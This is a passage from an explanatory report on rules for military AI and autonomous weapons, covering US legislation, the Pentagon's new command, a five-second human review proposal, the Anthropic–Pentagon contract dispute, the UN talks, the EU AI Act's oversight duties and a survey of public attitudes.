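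How much any such law covers depends on how it defines an autonomous weapon. Of two bills in the U.S. Congress, S. 4656 covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention, while S. 4697 covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Because of the word "or," S. 4697, read literally, includes a drone that only steers itself into a target its pilot has marked, which S. 4656 excludes. Tens of thousands of drones in Ukraine would count as autonomous weapons under one definition but not the other. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's existing definitions instead of replacing them.

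A House draft addresses software that recommends targets. It would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover Maven, but they could be as vague as the directive, and the Pentagon would write them itself.

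The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that draws on both chambers' versions. None of the June proposals will be law until Congress passes a final bill and the president signs it, and the negotiators may have dropped some of them.

### Orders to go faster

The administration has been pressing the armed forces to adopt AI more quickly. In June 2026, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to do so. Weaver (2026) reported the order in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* two days before the Senate committee finished its draft. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026) in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*.

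The new command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that calls for sending the president a nominee by 7 January and reaching a first working capability by 1 October 2027. The mission statement mentions scale, cost and "persistent combat power" but not human judgement, although Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the command's weapons.

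A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, and the Senate committee's bill would allow one for robotic and autonomous systems. This gives lawmakers some leverage, since they could make their approval depend on rules for human control. But according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come, so the Pentagon could start much of the work before Congress has settled the rules.

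### Would five seconds help?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for human judgement between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The group also wrote to the Senate and House Armed Services Committees in June, arguing in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that no operator should be "reduced to rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations".

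The lower end of the group's range comes from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. The group reads these studies as showing that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after seven. Other driving research found some judgements still improving at 20 seconds. The upper end comes from research on systems that help soldiers tell friend from foe, which found that position updates arriving ten seconds late made identification noticeably worse. This is weak evidence against a longer pause, because the soldiers were seeing old positions, whereas an operator who waits ten seconds can keep watching an up-to-date screen.

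The proposal exempts systems that shoot down incoming munitions, and operational commanders could waive the minimum delay in other cases. They could also require a longer delay, for instance where many civilians live nearby. The group kept the minimum short because it accepts that a rival with no delay would have an advantage in very fast fighting.

The table applies the proposal to errors from earlier cases.

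| Error | Time people had or took | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew mistakes a Tornado for a missile | About a minute | A working reply to a radio query, or a later look at the flight path |
| USS Vincennes mistakes a climbing airliner for a descending fighter | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Two altitude readings a few seconds apart |
| Analyst in Gaza approves a man using a militant's old phone | About 20 seconds | A second source on who had the phone |
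| Staff approve a school in Minab | Not public, but staff vetted whole lists in minutes | A recent satellite image |

In the first three cases, people had at least four times the proposed minimum. Five seconds of attention could have exposed only the Vincennes error. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute gains 125 feet in that time, which an officer could notice by reading the display twice. Detecting the other errors required information that was not on the screen.

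The group cites the Tornado shootdown and claims only that a minimum time could make a correction possible. By the official inquiry's figure, the Patriot crew had about twelve times that minimum, but no second source of data to check.

The rule also measures elapsed time, which may differ from the time an operator spends reviewing. If 200 recommendations arrive together, all become eligible for attack five seconds later, even if the operator has opened only one. Congress could fix this by requiring five seconds of review for each target. Even then, ten reviewers working around the clock could approve 172,800 targets a day.

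A five-second pause could still prevent some mistakes. It would help most where software recommends a target and permits an immediate attack, because an operator might notice a friendly symbol or a marker in the wrong town. It would cause little delay in most operations, since an aircraft that needs 20 minutes to reach its target can fly towards it during the pause.

The waiver needs more care because the commander who can grant it may also set the pace. In Gaza, officers reportedly reduced the number of sources required when demand for targets was highest. A commander would be less likely to waive the minimum routinely if someone outside the unit reviewed a record of each waiver.

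### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit how the armed forces use its software. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations it asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

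Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that such weapons might one day be important for national defence but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He said mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

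When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets it remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers, and the courts reached different results.

In August, a federal judge in California called one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing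 Claude, and Anthropic is considering a further appeal (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Each side has a reasonable concern. Officers need to know that a tool will work as expected in combat, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But "all lawful purposes" is a loose limit when the law does not define how much human judgement an attack requires. A contract is also a weak substitute for a law, because it covers only one supplier and the Pentagon can buy another company's model.

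Neither ruling settled how much human control a weapon needs. Anthropic's condition would still have allowed much of the present use, because a system like Maven, in which a person approves each attack, is not a fully autonomous weapon. A military could have accepted both of the company's limits and still approved the strike on Minab.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and landmines. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

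A 2025 draft from the group of government experts described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without an operator intervening. The draft would require states to maintain "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. This wording combines "judgement", the term the United States prefers, with "control", which many treaty supporters want. The draft sets no minimum time for a decision. Most of its limits would be applied in advance, and they would restrict a weapon that searches a town all day far more than one that protects a ship.

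The group's final report in September 2026 kept both words. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, who favours a treaty, considers the report heavily watered down.

States disagree about whether they need new law. At the November review conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one.

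In 2022, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Under its definition, a weapon is unacceptable only if, among other things, nobody can stop it once it has started, so a developer might avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

Since 2021, the Red Cross has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and limit the rest. After the conference, it regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

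Russia and the United States are right that existing law applies to every weapon, including those not yet invented. But the duty to take feasible precautions does not specify how much time a person must have to decide or what information they must see. A protocol could specify both if its negotiators were willing.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda and ended in the early hours of Saturday. In the account by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the central sentence changed as follows:

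- **Early in the week:** a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- **Friday afternoon:** the plan became a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
- **Overnight:** the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions".
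- **By 3:30:** "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. This is a small step beyond the group's previous task, which was only to formulate "elements of an instrument", although the Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant step forward". The United States and Russia can each still veto a binding text.

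Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the convention. Governments that could not get a ban on anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions through the convention wrote separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out the states most likely to build such weapons in large numbers, although it could still restrict their allies and make the weapons less acceptable.

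### Software that only recommends

The UN talks concern weapons that attack without human intervention, so decision support systems such as the Gospel, Lavender and Maven largely fall outside them. A treaty with this scope could give armies a reason to keep a nominal approver, because having a person take 20 seconds to press an approve button would exempt the system.

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that covers decision support, and dozens of governments have endorsed it. They commit to training the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and resist automation bias. The declaration is not binding and sets no standard for how much time or evidence an approval requires.

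On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The European Union has set more detailed duties for civilian systems. Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article explicitly mentions automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

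Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Normally, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Separate checks matter because, in the flight experiments, two people looking at the same display caught no more errors than one. The Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

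These rules do not apply to systems that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European employer that uses AI to sort job applications therefore has a more detailed legal duty to prevent automation bias than an army that uses AI to sort targets. Armies must still follow the laws of war, but those laws do not deal with software.

The table compares what each rule or proposal demands.

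| Rule or proposal | Of the person | Minimum time | Of the system | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Able to exercise "appropriate" judgement | None | Realistic testing, clear controls, limits on time and area | Pentagon policy |
| Senate committee draft | Must exercise that judgement | None | Means to supervise and stop it, records of target choice | Not law |
| Five-second rule | Has a chance to review | 5 seconds, with exemptions and waivers | Waits before attacking | Proposal by a campaign group |
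| UN expert group's 2025 draft | Judgement and control suited to the context | None | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | Talks continue until 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Able to understand, override and stop | None | Tools for oversight | Law, but not for military systems |

Only one of the five rules and proposals sets a time for checking a decision, and that time is shorter than the checks that failed in Gaza. Apart from the European rule on identifying people, none requires a second source or limits how many decisions one person may approve in an hour. Yet these conditions most affected whether people caught errors in the experiments and in the wars. They are also easier to audit than "judgement", since an inspector can count approvals and sources.

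### What the public accepts

Politicians may face more pressure over some of these systems than others. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: the United States, China, Taiwan and six in Europe, including Britain, Germany and Finland. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involved lethal force, and the other three, such as recommending evacuation routes, did not.

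People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses. The least popular use everywhere was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. An offensive system would probably have scored lower.

People's general view of AI predicted their answers best. Those who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher rated the six military uses 0.45 points higher on average, after the researchers adjusted for other attitudes, age, gender and education. Those whose support for using military force was one point higher rated the uses 0.17 points higher. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was barely related to the overall rating, but it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous weapon.

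People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. Some may have reasoned that if the technology is dangerous, their own country needs to have it. The survey cannot test that explanation because it took place at a single point in time. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

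The results suggest that the public would support restrictions on fully autonomous weapons more than restrictions on software that recommends targets. But respondents may have assumed that a person would check each recommendation carefully. The question about lethal decision support described only AI that identifies "potential targets for future air strikes" and did not specify how long anyone would spend checking them. People who find such software acceptable might answer differently if they knew that the check could last 20 seconds.
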